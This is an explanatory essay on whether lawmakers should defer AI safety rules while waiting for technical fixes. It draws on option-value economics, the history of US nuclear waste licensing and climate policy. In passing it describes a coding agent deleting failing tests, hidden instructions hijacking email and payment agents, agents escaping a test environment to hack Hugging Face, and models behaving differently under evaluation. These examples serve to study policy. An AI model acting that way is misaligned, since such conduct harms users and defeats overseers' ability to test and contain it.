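# Delaying AI Safety Rules in the Expectation of Technical Fixes

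## What is being claimed when a safety rule is put off

Governments considering AI safety laws often hear that they should wait, because researchers will soon have technical methods that remove the danger or reduce it to a tolerable level. In June 2023 Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. The turbojet had not been invented yet, he said in a talk covered by Fortune (2023), and engineers eventually made it very reliable. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a similar comparison with cars. He told an audience in New York that automatic emergency braking improved alongside engines and that AI safety will likewise improve as the technology matures, according to The Korea Daily's *Jensen Huang — AI Safety and Development Must Accelerate Together*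 (2026). LeCun was objecting to rules that would stall AI development, and Huang to calls to slow it down, but neither was discussing a particular bill. A legislator deciding on a bill needs a more precise version of the argument and terms for stating it.

A binding safety requirement is a legal duty to meet a safety condition, with a penalty for failure. A company's published promise to test its models is not binding, because the company can drop it without penalty. California's SB 1047, a vetoed 2024 bill on the largest AI models, and New York's RAISE Act both contain such duties. Both measures are fairly mild because, according to an article in Lawfare, they bar private lawsuits and cap penalties at a level unlikely to ruin a firm.

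An expected fix is a technical method, not yet available, that someone predicts will remove or greatly reduce a danger. A deferral is a decision to postpone a binding requirement rather than reject it as not worth having. Because a legislature that defers a requirement leaves open whether it is worth having, it should be able to say what it is waiting for and what would end the wait.

### Alignment fixes and security fixes

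An alignment fix makes a model pursue the goals its developer intended. Suppose a company tells a coding agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent deletes the failing tests instead of repairing the program. A training method that reliably led agents to repair the program, even when nobody was checking, would be an alignment fix.

A security fix stops people from misusing, stealing or hijacking a model. For example, an assistant that reads a user's email might open a message containing hidden instructions to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. A filter that prevented the assistant from ever following such instructions would be a security fix.

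*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a long research plan from Google DeepMind, distinguishes misuse, where the adversary is the user, from misalignment, where the adversary is the AI system itself. Fixes for the two overlap in practice. The plan's second line of defence against a misaligned model is monitoring and access control, which are borrowed from computer security and limit the damage when training has failed.

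Forecasts for containment and alignment can still diverge. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Don't ship the product* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told the journalist Ezra Klein that the incident revealed two engineering problems: testers had to contain their agents properly, and they had to tell the software which ways of reaching an objective are off limits. Within a week Nvidia had a product for containment. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) describes one component that isolates agents and restricts their access to files, networks and credentials, and another that watches from outside and, according to Nvidia, can stop a straying agent in milliseconds. Nothing comparable appeared for alignment, which *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development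 Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) still called an unsolved technical problem in October. The claim that "better safety methods are coming" is therefore too vague to justify deferring a rule unless someone specifies which method is coming and which danger it addresses.

### Three reasons for waiting

People who want to put off a rule may be waiting for quite different things.

Some people who want to delay a rule are waiting to learn whether the harm is real. The policy writer Dean Ball opposed SB 1047 on this ground in Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, and Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, also sees value in finding out where problems arise. This kind of wait ends when evidence shows whether the harm is real, and if it isn't, neither a rule nor a technical fix is needed.

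Others accept the danger but are waiting for standards or tests that companies can use to check whether they comply, as the European Union did when it postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Such standards can be hard to write. One much-discussed proposal would make developers submit a safety case, a structured argument that a model will not cause harm or escape control, for outside auditors to judge. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that it is hard even to write an industry standard for what a safety case should look like. Once a usable standard is published, the wait ends and the rule applies.

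Waiting for a technical fix is a third reason to delay a rule. The danger is real enough to need fixing, and a test may already exist. Those who wait are betting that a new method will make the rule unnecessary, or so cheap to comply with that imposing it early would have been a waste.

Speakers sometimes give both reasons for delay, that the harm is still hypothetical and that a technical fix will come, without separating them. At a G20 event in September 2026, Huang argued that governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" and leave hypothetical harm alone. He then, in Hong's account, compared AI to cars, which became safer as they advanced. One can consistently hold both views, but evidence for one does not support the other. A confirmed break-in by an AI agent weakens the case for waiting to see whether such break-ins happen, but it does not change the forecast of a fix. A decision-maker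 who hears the two reasons together should ask which would still hold after the next incident.

Waiting to learn more is also a poor option for some harms. Shah and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, developers have to prepare before there is clear evidence of the capabilities that would cause them, because waiting to observe the harm first is unacceptable. For these harms, much of the case for delaying rules has to rest on the expected technical fix.

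### The six claims

The argument from an expected fix comes apart into six claims, each of which someone can check.

1. A fix will come.
2. It will come by a stated time.
3. It will work well enough.
4. Developers will adopt it without a rule.
5. The harm in the meantime is bearable or reversible.
6. The rule can still be made later if the fix fails.

Suppose a country is debating a law that would fine any company whose AI agents can pay bills unless it shows, before launch, that text hidden in an invoice cannot hijack them. The industry association asks for a two-year deferral, saying that a hijack-proof design is nearly ready. The design might never leave the laboratory, in which case the country will have been exposed for two years without any benefit. It might take six years, and the association would ask for two more extensions. It might arrive on time but stop only nine attacks in ten,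 and thieves could then send ten times as many invoices and succeed as often as before. It might work perfectly but add four seconds to each payment, and companies might reject it for fear of being slower than their competitors. Even if every company adopts it in month 24, a hijacked agent might already have wired a pension fund's money in month nine to accounts from which nobody can recover it. Or the design might fail and the legislature might return to its bill, but by then agents could be paying half the country's invoices, and no minister would risk interrupting them.

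The claim that the rule can still be made later differs from the others because it matters only if the fix disappoints, and nobody can know beforehand that it won't. If the claims about arrival, timing, effectiveness and adoption each have an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before them hold, the fix has a 41% chance of working (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). In the other 59% of cases, the outcome depends on how bad the interim harm is and whether the legislature can still act.

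If one of the claims is false, this argument for deferring the rule fails, but the rule might still be badly drafted or aimed at the wrong thing.

People disagree about whether a fix will come at all partly because they disagree about what sort of problem alignment is. The blogger Decker, in *AI Alignment is the Default*, compares it to aviation safety, where engineers have no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash but find and patch particular faults one after another. If that is right, fixes will keep coming as long as people keep using the systems. Westover holds that nobody currently knows, "even in theory", how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, an essay in Scientific American, goes further and raises the possibility that real solutions will never come. The main question is whether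 engineers will notice the important failures in time to patch them, since an AI model, unlike metal fatigue in an engine, might behave differently during an inspection.

The optimistic comparisons to the turbojet and the emergency brake are weakest on timing, because they don't indicate when fixes for AI will arrive. Shah and colleagues write that some safety approaches could give stronger, more general guarantees but may not be ready in time, while others will be ready sooner "but with rough edges". Since they thought it plausible that powerful AI would exist by 2030, they mostly chose methods that developers can apply quickly to existing training. A calendar date may also be the wrong thing to ask for, because a fix that arrives in 2028 as promised is still late if the models it was built for are obsolete by then. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports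 that in September 2026 major developers backed a call by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, to slow frontier development because capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards.

A claim that a technical fix will work "well enough" needs a number or a test, fixed in advance. In the Scientific American essay, Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, says that "there is no 'perfect' in the real world", only good enough and not good enough, and that the bar depends on how the technology develops. That is reasonable for engineering but awkward for a legislature, because whoever sets the bar afterwards can declare almost any method a success. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) reviews a proposal to build obedience to the law into AI agents and finds no robust way to guarantee that obedience beforehand. Experiments have also shown capable models detecting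 that they are being evaluated and adjusting their behaviour to pass, which creates a risk that Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance". A security fix is usually easier to judge, because outsiders can attack it and count how often they get through.

The adoption claim gets the least attention and may be the weakest. Hong reports that an Nvidia vice president said the company's new platform could have stopped the Hugging Face breach "if it was being used in frontier labs for model evaluation early on". Running untrusted software in a sealed environment is an old technique, so at least part of the failure was not using containment methods that already existed. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, puts the responsibility on the developers, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. But more than 1,300 employees of AI labs signed a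 letter describing intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down on its own. Huang rejected that premise when Klein raised it, saying that no one is pushing the labs to ship untested products. Yet Dina reports that Huang himself estimates most labs put 80% of their effort into capability, though he expects that balance to flip.

The comparisons with planes and cars also count against relying on voluntary adoption. Decker's example of how aviation patches a fault is that "we mandate inspections of engines". Huang wants outside auditors and review boards like those in the aviation and car industries. Those industries became much safer under binding rules, so their history is little evidence of whether developers would adopt a fix without a rule requiring it.

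Interim harm has to be judged separately for each danger. MacCarthy and Beier write that badly designed experiments led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States over the summer of 2026, all from models that customers could not yet use. They also cite a report that companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents. One could fairly call much of this harm bearable, since owners can repair a website, though they can't recall leaked data. But we can't infer from break-ins of this size that the harm would be bearable if a stolen model helped someone build a weapon.

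Even Winter and Bullock (2026), who are wary of regulating early, argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should prepare now to make rules later. They would avoid heavy rules for the time being but build up the staff, information and legal powers that governments need to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. This capacity takes a long time to build, and they argue that if governments start only once the risks are unmistakable, the window for proportionate action will probably have closed. On their view, if a rule is deferred without preparation, the claim that it can be made later fails almost by default. A similar move is to reject a state bill and ask for a federal law instead. According to Lawfare, that makes sense only if critics of the bill can describe the better law and have reason to think Congress will offer it.

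### Four quantities

The claims become easier to compare with numbers attached. The figures here belong to the invented invoice law and are only for illustration.

The hazard rate is the chance that a harm occurs in a given month or year, if it has not occurred already. If a serious hijacking has a 2% chance of happening each month, the chance of at least one during a 24-month deferral is 1 − 0.98²⁴, or about 38%.

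The arrival rate is the chance that the expected fix arrives in a given year if it has not arrived already. At 30% a year, the chance of having the hijack-proof design within two years is 1 − 0.7², or 51%, so the design the association calls "nearly ready" is about as likely as not to arrive in that time. A constant rate implies that the fix will arrive eventually. Someone who doubts this can add a separate probability that it never arrives, or let the rate fall with each year that passes without success.

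The discount rate is the yearly rate at which later costs and benefits count for less than present ones. At 5% a year, a compliance bill of $10 million due in two years counts as 10 ÷ 1.05², or about $9.1 million, today. Postponing the same bill by two years therefore saves about $0.9 million in present value. Discounting also reduces the weight given to future harms, which is one reason people argue about the rate.

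A sunk cost is a cost of adopting a rule that nobody can recover if the rule is later lifted. If companies spend $10 million complying and could get $3 million back by reselling equipment, the sunk cost is $7 million. If the technical fix arrives a month after the law takes effect and makes it pointless, waiting would have saved companies that $7 million.

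## Weighing the costs that cannot be undone

The $7 million sunk cost in the invoice example is a reason to wait, but an early rule can also have a sunk benefit, which is the permanent harm that acting now would avoid and later action could not. If a hijacked agent empties a pension fund during the deferral, for example, a law passed afterwards won't bring the money back. Economists have been comparing sunk costs with sunk benefits since the 1970s, mostly using forests, factories and polluted lakes as examples, and most of their reasoning applies to AI.

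### The forest and the factory

Two papers in environmental economics argued that keeping a decision open has a value of its own. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied development that does lasting environmental damage and concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict it to some extent. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Planners often replace an uncertain future value, such as what a forest will be worth to the next generation, with its average. Henry proved that planners who do this make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

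OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a government that can clear a forest for farmland now, clear it one period later, or keep it. Keeping the forest throughout is worth 320 if it turns out to be very valuable, perhaps because of its genetic material, and 60 if it turns out to be worth little. Keeping it for one period and then clearing it is worth 140 in either case.

Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely and clearing the forest at once is worth 200. Clearing has the higher value in a standard cost-benefit analysis, which compares 200 with 190, the average value of keeping the forest for good. But the government could also keep the forest for one period, find out what it is worth, and clear it only if its value is low. That plan is worth 230, the average of 320 and 140. The extra 30 over the best immediate commitment is the quasi-option value, the gain from putting off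 an irreversible decision until the government knows more.

*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) stresses that irreversible development can still be the best choice if its benefits are large enough, even when quasi-option value is positive. In the forest example, if clearing the forest at once were worth 240, the government should do so.

Economists found the same effect in business investment. The standard reference is Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*, but *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives a simple example. A firm can spend $800 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At a discount rate of 10%, building now has a net present value of $300. Waiting a year and building only if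 the price rises is worth $386, so the option value of waiting is $86. Because waiting loses a year of sales, the firm should build immediately if the factory costs less than $642.

Fisher (1997) showed in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the forest and factory calculations are formally equivalent. In both, waiting is valuable only because the decision-maker learns something in the meantime.

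The two examples lead to opposite conclusions about an AI safety rule. The argument favours adopting a rule now if releasing a dangerous model is like clearing a forest, because the rule keeps options open, but it favours waiting if the rule is like a factory, with compliance costs that nobody can recover.

### The regulator's option

Rinehart applies the factory argument to AI. A "real option" is a firm's right, but not its obligation, to invest later, and Rinehart says that regulators hold one too, since they can act now or keep their authority in reserve. The full value of a new rule therefore includes its effect on future flexibility as well as its immediate net benefits. Rinehart adds that AI is already subject to law in the meantime, pointing to more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents that bear on it, along with consumer protection law and the power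 to recall products. He accepts that waiting has a downside for companies that deploy AI, because the regulator's flexibility creates legal uncertainty for them.

Rinehart is right that the choice is between acting now and acting later, not between acting now and never acting. But he gives no figures, so his argument shows that waiting has some value, but not that it has much. He also counts only the flexibility lost to rules, although harm can reduce flexibility too. For example, the power to recall products is of little use once thousands of people have copied a model. Some critics think the risks are too high to wait. Rinehart replies that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. That is plausible if a danger builds slowly enough for someone to detect and stop it, but not if the damage is done before anyone notices.

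Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, puts both kinds of irreversibility in one framework. A power company that installs scrubbers to clean its exhaust can't get the money back if the rule turns out to be unnecessary. But acid rain may damage an ecosystem permanently, and preventing that damage is a sunk benefit of adopting the rule in time. Standard cost-benefit analysis ignores both the sunk costs, which makes rules look better than they are, and the sunk benefits, which makes them look worse. Someone who considers only the option to wait corrects the first error but not the second.

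### A worked example

Which effect is larger depends on the numbers. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives an example simple enough to check by hand.

A country emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant each year. Each ton in the accumulated stock does $20 of damage a year, and the stock decays by 2% a year. The discount rate is 4%. A policy would cut emissions to zero permanently, at a sunk cost of $2 billion. The country can adopt it now or wait ten years, by which time it will know whether the damage per ton has fallen to $10 a year or risen to $30, which are equally likely.

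Because the pollution decays and future damage is discounted, a ton emitted today does about $333 of damage in present value (20 ÷ (0.04 + 0.02)). Emitting 300,000 tons does $100 million of damage, and emitting that much every year forever does $100 million ÷ 0.04, or $2.5 billion. The policy costs $2 billion, so a simple cost-benefit analysis favours acting now by $0.5 billion.

Now suppose the country waits and adopts the policy only if the damage turns out to be $30. At that point, the policy is worth its cost if the damage is above $16. Acting now costs $2 billion for certain. Waiting carries a 50% chance of paying $2 billion in ten years, which has a present value of $0.670 billion. The opportunity cost of acting now is the difference, $1.330 billion.

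But waiting means ten more years of emissions, which do $0.824 billion of damage. And if the damage per ton turns out to be low, the country never adopts the policy and lives with the pollution, at an expected cost of $0.419 billion. Together these make $1.243 billion, the opportunity benefit of acting now. Since this is less than $1.330 billion, waiting is better by $0.087 billion, even though acting now easily passed the simple test.

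Changing the assumptions changes the answer, as these results from Pindyck show (in billions of dollars):

| Change to the example | Opportunity cost of acting now | Opportunity benefit of acting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait, by 0.087 |
| Pollution decays by 1% a year instead of 2% | 1.330 | 1.492 | Act now, by 0.162 |
| Future damage is $0 or $40 instead of $10 or $30 | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait, by 0.506 |
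| Both of these changes | 1.330 | 0.989 | Wait, by 0.341 |
| The country can recover 90% of the cost if it repeals the policy | 0.726 | 0.824 | Act now, by 0.098 |

In the original example, waiting is better than acting now by less than 5% of the policy's cost, and halving the pollution's decay rate is enough to reverse that result. This change does not isolate the effect of irreversibility, however, because longer-lasting pollution also does more total damage. The simple analysis also shifts toward acting now, with the advantage rising from $0.5 billion to $1 billion.

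Supporters of deferral most often overlook the last row. If the country can get most of its money back by repealing the policy, adopting it early also keeps options open. In this example, acting now is better once the recoverable share passes about 75%. Pindyck notes that a cost can be recoverable without a refund. If it consists of yearly spending that would stop on repeal, the country saves whatever it has not yet spent.

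### Good news and bad news

Wider uncertainty favours waiting, even though a range of $0 to $40 includes a worse outcome than a range of $10 to $30. Pindyck explains this with what he calls the "good news principle". If the damage turns out to be high, the country has the policy from year ten onwards whether or not it waited. If the damage turns out to be $10, the policy avoids only $1.25 billion of damage from year ten onwards, less than the $2 billion a country that acted early has already spent. If it turns out to be $0, the policy avoids none from then on, so the better the news, the more the country would have gained by waiting. With the average held constant, then, only the good outcome affects the value of waiting.

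A similar principle applies to investors. According to *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980), a firm should invest when the cost of delay exceeds the probability that it will soon regret investing, multiplied by the size of the regret. The difference is that a firm regrets building a factory when the news is bad, while a government regrets paying for a safety rule when the news about the danger is good.

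The severity of the worst case still matters to a legislator's decision when it raises the average damage. In Pindyck's example the average stays at $20, so whenever the bad outcome gets worse, the good outcome gets better by the same amount. New evidence about a danger seldom changes both outcomes this way. Suppose the high figure rises to $50 and the low one stays at $10. The expected damage per ton after year ten is then $30, and the pollution emitted during the wait does about $1.13 billion of damage instead of $0.82 billion. Acting now is better by about $0.22 billion.

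A more serious problem for AI is that the example assumes the country can still adopt the policy in year ten if the news is bad, and get its full benefit from then on. That is reasonable for a pollutant that accumulates gradually, but it fails if a catastrophe can happen before the decision date. If a state delays a rule requiring safeguards on models that could help someone make a pathogen, and an outbreak then shows that the rule was needed, adopting it will be too late to prevent that outbreak.

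Suppose the example also includes a disaster that the policy would prevent. The disaster can happen only if damage is high, in which case it has a 2% chance of striking within the ten years, so the chance as seen from today is 1%. If nothing else changes, waiting loses its $0.087 billion advantage once the disaster would cost more than $8.7 billion in present value. In the version with damage of $0 or $40, where waiting had a much larger advantage, the disaster would have to cost about $51 billion. If the policy prevented only half of such disasters, both thresholds would double.

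When a catastrophe could happen while legislators wait, bad news matters as well as good, and greater uncertainty does not automatically favour waiting. Whether it does depends on how much of the uncertainty is about whether a rule would be wasted and how much is about whether a disaster would happen in the meantime. A legislature needs to estimate the probability of a disaster, the harm it would do and how much the rule would help. Without even rough ranges for these, it has no basis for saying that the option value of waiting is positive on balance.

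Economists have disagreed about how much a possible catastrophe should change policy. Pindyck thought that the random arrival of a catastrophe has a very limited effect because it works like a higher discount rate, making the distant future count for less. This is most convincing if policy barely changes the odds. *The Optimal Control of a Stock Pollutant with Sunk Capital* (Narain and Fisher, 2000) models a catastrophe that becomes more likely as pollution builds up. It finds that more permanent pollution calls for more long-run investment in controlling it, while making the control equipment harder to convert back to other uses has no effect on that investment. These results hold under certain conditions, but not under some other definitions of "sunk" and "permanent" that economists use. The model also leaves out learning over time, so it supports taking permanent harm seriously but can't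 be used to work out how long to wait.

Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, offer a useful way to identify when waiting stops being worthwhile. Their example is a lake where pollution drives out the trout and a less desirable fish takes over. Even if the water later becomes clean, the trout may not return. Fisher and Hanemann call a period "critical" if failing to act in it means that acting later will never be worthwhile, whatever anyone learns. After that period, further information about the danger has no value for the decision because it can't change what anyone should do. The prospect of learning more is therefore a reason to act during a critical period, since otherwise no one can use what they learn.

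A period is critical if later action would not be worth its cost. Some loss may be permanent without making later action pointless. Cleaning a lake, for example, might be worthwhile for swimmers even after the trout have gone. Fisher and Hanemann also found that if irreversible damage begins only after a lag, the effect on the timing of action is ambiguous, because the authority still has time to learn and respond. A legislature told that its window for action is closing should therefore ask which decisions will become useless and when.

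### When the irreversibility effect fails

The irreversibility effect is the tendency of decision-makers who expect to learn more to prefer choices that keep more options open. It does not always hold, and it often provides no clear guidance on safety rules.

The most common problem is that no available choice keeps every option open. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) describes two opposite forms of caution: emitting less now in case the damage is permanent, and investing less in pollution control in case the equipment proves useless. In an earlier three-period model by Kolstad, which Pindyck summarises, faster learning leads to lower emissions at the start if controlling pollution has no sunk costs. If some of the costs are sunk, uncertainty could raise or lower early emissions. Most AI safety rules involve some sunk costs, so the theory does not support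 the claim that uncertainty by itself favours either a rule or a deferral.

*Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) examines a more technical difficulty that Larry Epstein raised in 1980. Epstein looked at how the value of doing slightly more now changes with the beliefs the decision-maker might hold later. If that relationship is concave (curves downwards), better information leads to doing less now, and if it is convex (curves upwards), to doing more. Neither shape is guaranteed, so better information may not lead to the more flexible choice.

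Epstein's example was a saver who will soon learn what return a later investment will earn. Saving more now leaves more choices open. But if the saver strongly prefers steady spending, expecting to learn the return can be a reason to spend more today and keep fewer choices open, because better information will make the later money go further.

Epstein also thought that a firm choosing how much machinery to buy could violate the effect. Narain and colleagues disagree. They argue that a small stock of machinery gives the firm the most flexibility if workers can easily replace machines, and a large stock does if they can't. With flexibility defined this way, the firm behaves as the effect predicts. They accept the saver as an exception but regard it as a special case, since most policy analysis adds up discounted benefits over time. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, from the research institute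 Resources for the Future, likewise reports that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised but fails when people are unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. A legislature that adds up costs and benefits across years can usually ignore Epstein's exception, but one that cares more about avoiding a single terrible year than about the total can't.

The option value of waiting also disappears if nobody will learn anything useful in the meantime. Bernanke points out that uncertainty does not affect an investment decision if it is unlikely to shrink soon. Anyone proposing to defer a rule therefore needs to explain what they expect to learn during the delay.

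Even when the effect holds, it may be small compared with ordinary disagreements about costs and benefits. According to the OECD, a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that basic questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world, mattered considerably more. By contrast, in a survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the value people placed on keeping a year's chance to learn more was over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement, though the sample was only 158 people. With so little evidence, a legislature would usually do better to improve its basic estimates of harm and cost before arguing about option values.

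### Which AI harms can be undone

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. When a developer publishes the weights, people around the world can copy them, remove the safeguards and keep using the result. The developer can take down the original download page but not the copies. The critical period for a rule about whether and how to release that model therefore ends at publication. Requiring tests for dangerous abilities before then could have a large sunk benefit. If the same requirement were introduced a month after publication, it would have none for that model, although it could still apply to the next one.

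The danger from a permanent copy can still fade, however. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the extra risk may fall as defenders use similar tools to repair them. In terms of Pindyck's example, the harm has a decay rate. Protecting people against a newly designed pathogen could take much longer, so the danger from publishing the same model may fade more slowly in biology than in cybersecurity. If equally capable models become available elsewhere, the extra risk from this developer's model also shrinks, but the overall danger remains.

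Stolen weights are just as hard to get back. At first only one government or criminal group may have them, which limits how many people can misuse them. But the developer may not know about the theft, and even if police seize a server, they can't be sure it held the only copy. A legislature should therefore treat weight theft as irreversible when it considers a security requirement.

An online service is different because the model stays on the developer's computers and users only send it requests. If the assistant starts giving dangerous advice, the developer can add a filter, block certain accounts or shut it down. Cutting off access ends any harm that depends on it, and this is the strongest case for waiting. But shutting down an assistant does not erase weapon instructions that a user has already saved, return money that it sent to a thief or make leaked medical records private again.

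Calling a service recallable also assumes that the developer keeps control of it. A product that looked recallable at launch no longer is if an agent can break out of its environment, as OpenAI's agents did before they reached Hugging Face, or if someone steals the weights. A legislature can allow for this by estimating the chance of losing control separately from the harm the service would do in normal use.

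### Which costs of a rule can be undone

Compliance spending can often be stopped if a law is repealed. Most audit fees and salaries for compliance staff end when the legal duty ends. But a company that has built a secure data centre or rewritten its software to comply can't recover that money, except for whatever it can resell or would have wanted anyway. A $10 million cost that is mainly for building work therefore justifies a longer wait than a $10 million cost for five years of audits, because repeal after one year would save most of the audit money.

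Companies may also delay permanent changes if they think a rule could soon end. Pindyck observes that this makes more of the cost recoverable, because firms put off some of their investments until they know whether the policy will last. With a safety rule, however, the delayed investments may be the ones that would have made their systems safer.

Products that never appear are a more serious loss. If a rule delays a good diagnostic tool by two years, repealing the rule won't help a patient whose cancer went undetected in the meantime. That loss is as permanent as the harms the rule is meant to prevent, and supporters of early action should count it the same way. If a shopping assistant is postponed, its users go without a convenience for a while and its maker loses some sales, but the product can launch later. The damage may last longer if a small company runs out of money while it waits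 and its engineers move on. The value of forgone products is hard to estimate because nobody can observe how well they would have worked, but leaving them out amounts to assuming they were worthless.

The costs of obsolete rules are only partly reversible. A legislature can repeal an outdated testing requirement and end the spending on it, but repeal takes time and political effort. Pindyck writes that adopting a policy has large political sunk costs and that changing an existing one is also difficult, and he names the Clean Air Act as a policy whose irreversibility is often inherent. If lawmakers expect an AI rule to stay in force for years after it has stopped being useful, they should count the spending in those years as part of its sunk cost, even if repeal could end that spending at any time. The same political difficulty can also make a rule hard to pass later, so it isn't only a reason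 to defer.

Reversible costs and harms matter only while they last, but permanent ones remain after the legislature changes its mind. Deferring a whole bill is therefore often a mistake. Suppose a bill requires companies to label the output of online chatbots and to test models before publishing their weights. A poor label is easy to correct next year, so waiting for a better labelling method may do little harm. Waiting for a better test of models is riskier, because every model published in the meantime stays published. If the bill also requires expensive vaults to protect weights from theft, there could be a permanent loss whether lawmakers require the vaults now or wait. They would have to compare the likely harm from a theft with the money wasted if a cheaper form of protection soon arrived.

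## Forecasting the fix from the record of nuclear waste and climate policy

Lawmakers weighing the harm from a theft against the price of a vault need to know when cheaper protection is likely to arrive. Governments have relied on similar forecasts before. For almost three decades, US regulators licensed nuclear reactors on a formal finding that a permanent store for the waste would exist in time. In the 1990s, some economists wanted to postpone most cuts in greenhouse gas emissions until clean technology was cheaper, and later climate plans counted on power stations that would capture their own carbon dioxide. These forecasts included dates, costs and quantities, so we can compare them with what happened.

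### The repository that was due by 2009

Spent reactor fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and the usual plan is to bury it in a repository, a network of tunnels mined deep in stable rock. The United States had no such repository in the 1970s. The Natural Resources Defense Council argued that the law required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to find that the waste could be disposed of safely before it let a reactor operate. The NRC rejected the group's petition in 1977, in effect putting off a safety condition because it expected a fix. But it added that it "would not continue to license reactors" without reasonable confidence that safe disposal would come in due course, according to its own history in the Federal Register (NRC 2010).

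In 1979 a federal appeals court asked whether a solution for nuclear waste would be ready when the licences of two nuclear plants expired, between 2007 and 2009. The NRC answered in 1984 that it had "reasonable assurance" of at least one repository by those same years, which suggests that the court's question influenced the forecast.

In 1990 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved its predicted date for a nuclear waste repository to the first quarter of the twenty-first century. It reviewed its findings again in 1999 and concluded that events had confirmed them. The 2009 draft of its *Waste Confidence Decision Update* predicted a repository between 2050 and 2060, but the final version in December 2010 gave no date.

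| Year of the prediction | When a repository would be available | Longest wait still expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 2007–2009 | 25 years |
| 1990 | By 2025 | 35 years |
| 2009 (draft) | 2050–2060 | 51 years |
| 2010 (final) | "When necessary" | No date |

After 25 years, the expected wait was twice as long as it had been at the start, yet the NRC expressed its confidence each time with the same phrase, "reasonable assurance".

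In 2012 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the 2010 finding. The judges held that the NRC should have considered what would happen if nobody ever built a repository, and had not properly studied leaks and fires in the pools where plants keep spent fuel. The agency stopped issuing final reactor licences and renewals while it carried out a new environmental study. The documents listed in NRC's *Continued Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel* show that it resumed issuing them in August 2014.

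The 2014 replacement rule relies on a study of what happens if the fuel stays in storage for 60 years after a reactor's licence ends, for another century after that, or indefinitely. It no longer depends on a date for the repository. The court upheld this rule in 2016 and told its challengers to take their concerns to Congress. In 2026 the United States still has no repository for this fuel, so the 1990 forecast has failed as well.

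### Technical and political causes

In 1984, the NRC claimed that a repository was technically feasible and that one would be open by 2009. The first claim has held up fairly well. The US government has been burying a different type of waste, from nuclear weapons work, in a New Mexico salt bed since 1999.

Politics explains much of why the second claim failed. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Developments Relating to Nuclear Waste Storage and Disposal* describes how Congress set up a scientific process in 1982 to choose among several sites. The states under consideration objected, and in 1987 Congress ended work everywhere except Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Nevada opposed the project and refused it permanent water rights. Annual funding fell from $572 million in 2005 to $197 million in 2010. The Obama administration then tried to withdraw the licence application, and Congress stopped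 funding the project. When a court ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to resume its review in 2013, the agency had about $11 million left for it. Its staff finished their safety report in 2015 and found that the application met all the requirements except those on land and water rights.

The delay was also partly technical and legal. The Department of Energy was supposed to start collecting spent fuel in 1998 but did not apply for a licence to build the repository until 2008, before the Obama administration took office. Scientists spent much of that time studying the site, while lawyers fought over the safety standard. Opponents then raised 318 objections to the application, and the licensing boards accepted all but 17 of them for a hearing that never finished. The staff's report is good evidence that the design could have worked, but the repository never received a licence.

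The delay has cost taxpayers billions of dollars, paid to utilities that sued because the Department of Energy broke its contracts to collect the fuel. In 2016 the fuel was stored at 60 operating nuclear plants, 14 closed ones and a national laboratory. However, no accident with stored fuel in the United States has caused a major release of radiation, and a future repository could still take the fuel. The failed forecast did limited harm because the pools and the steel and concrete casks were a good temporary safeguard. Before taking comfort from this case, a legislature that is deferring an AI rule should ask whether it has an equally dependable safeguard.

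### The argument for cutting emissions later

Climate policy had no equivalent to this safe storage, since carbon dioxide builds up in the air while governments wait. The best-known case for waiting anyway was *Economic and Environmental Choices in the Stabilization of Atmospheric CO2 Concentrations* (Wigley, Richels and Edmonds, 1996), by a climate scientist and two economists. The paper designed new emission paths that would keep carbon dioxide below a given ceiling. One ceiling was 550 parts per million (ppm), about twice the pre-industrial level. The world could stay below it by cutting emissions steadily from the start, or by letting them grow for some decades and then cutting faster.

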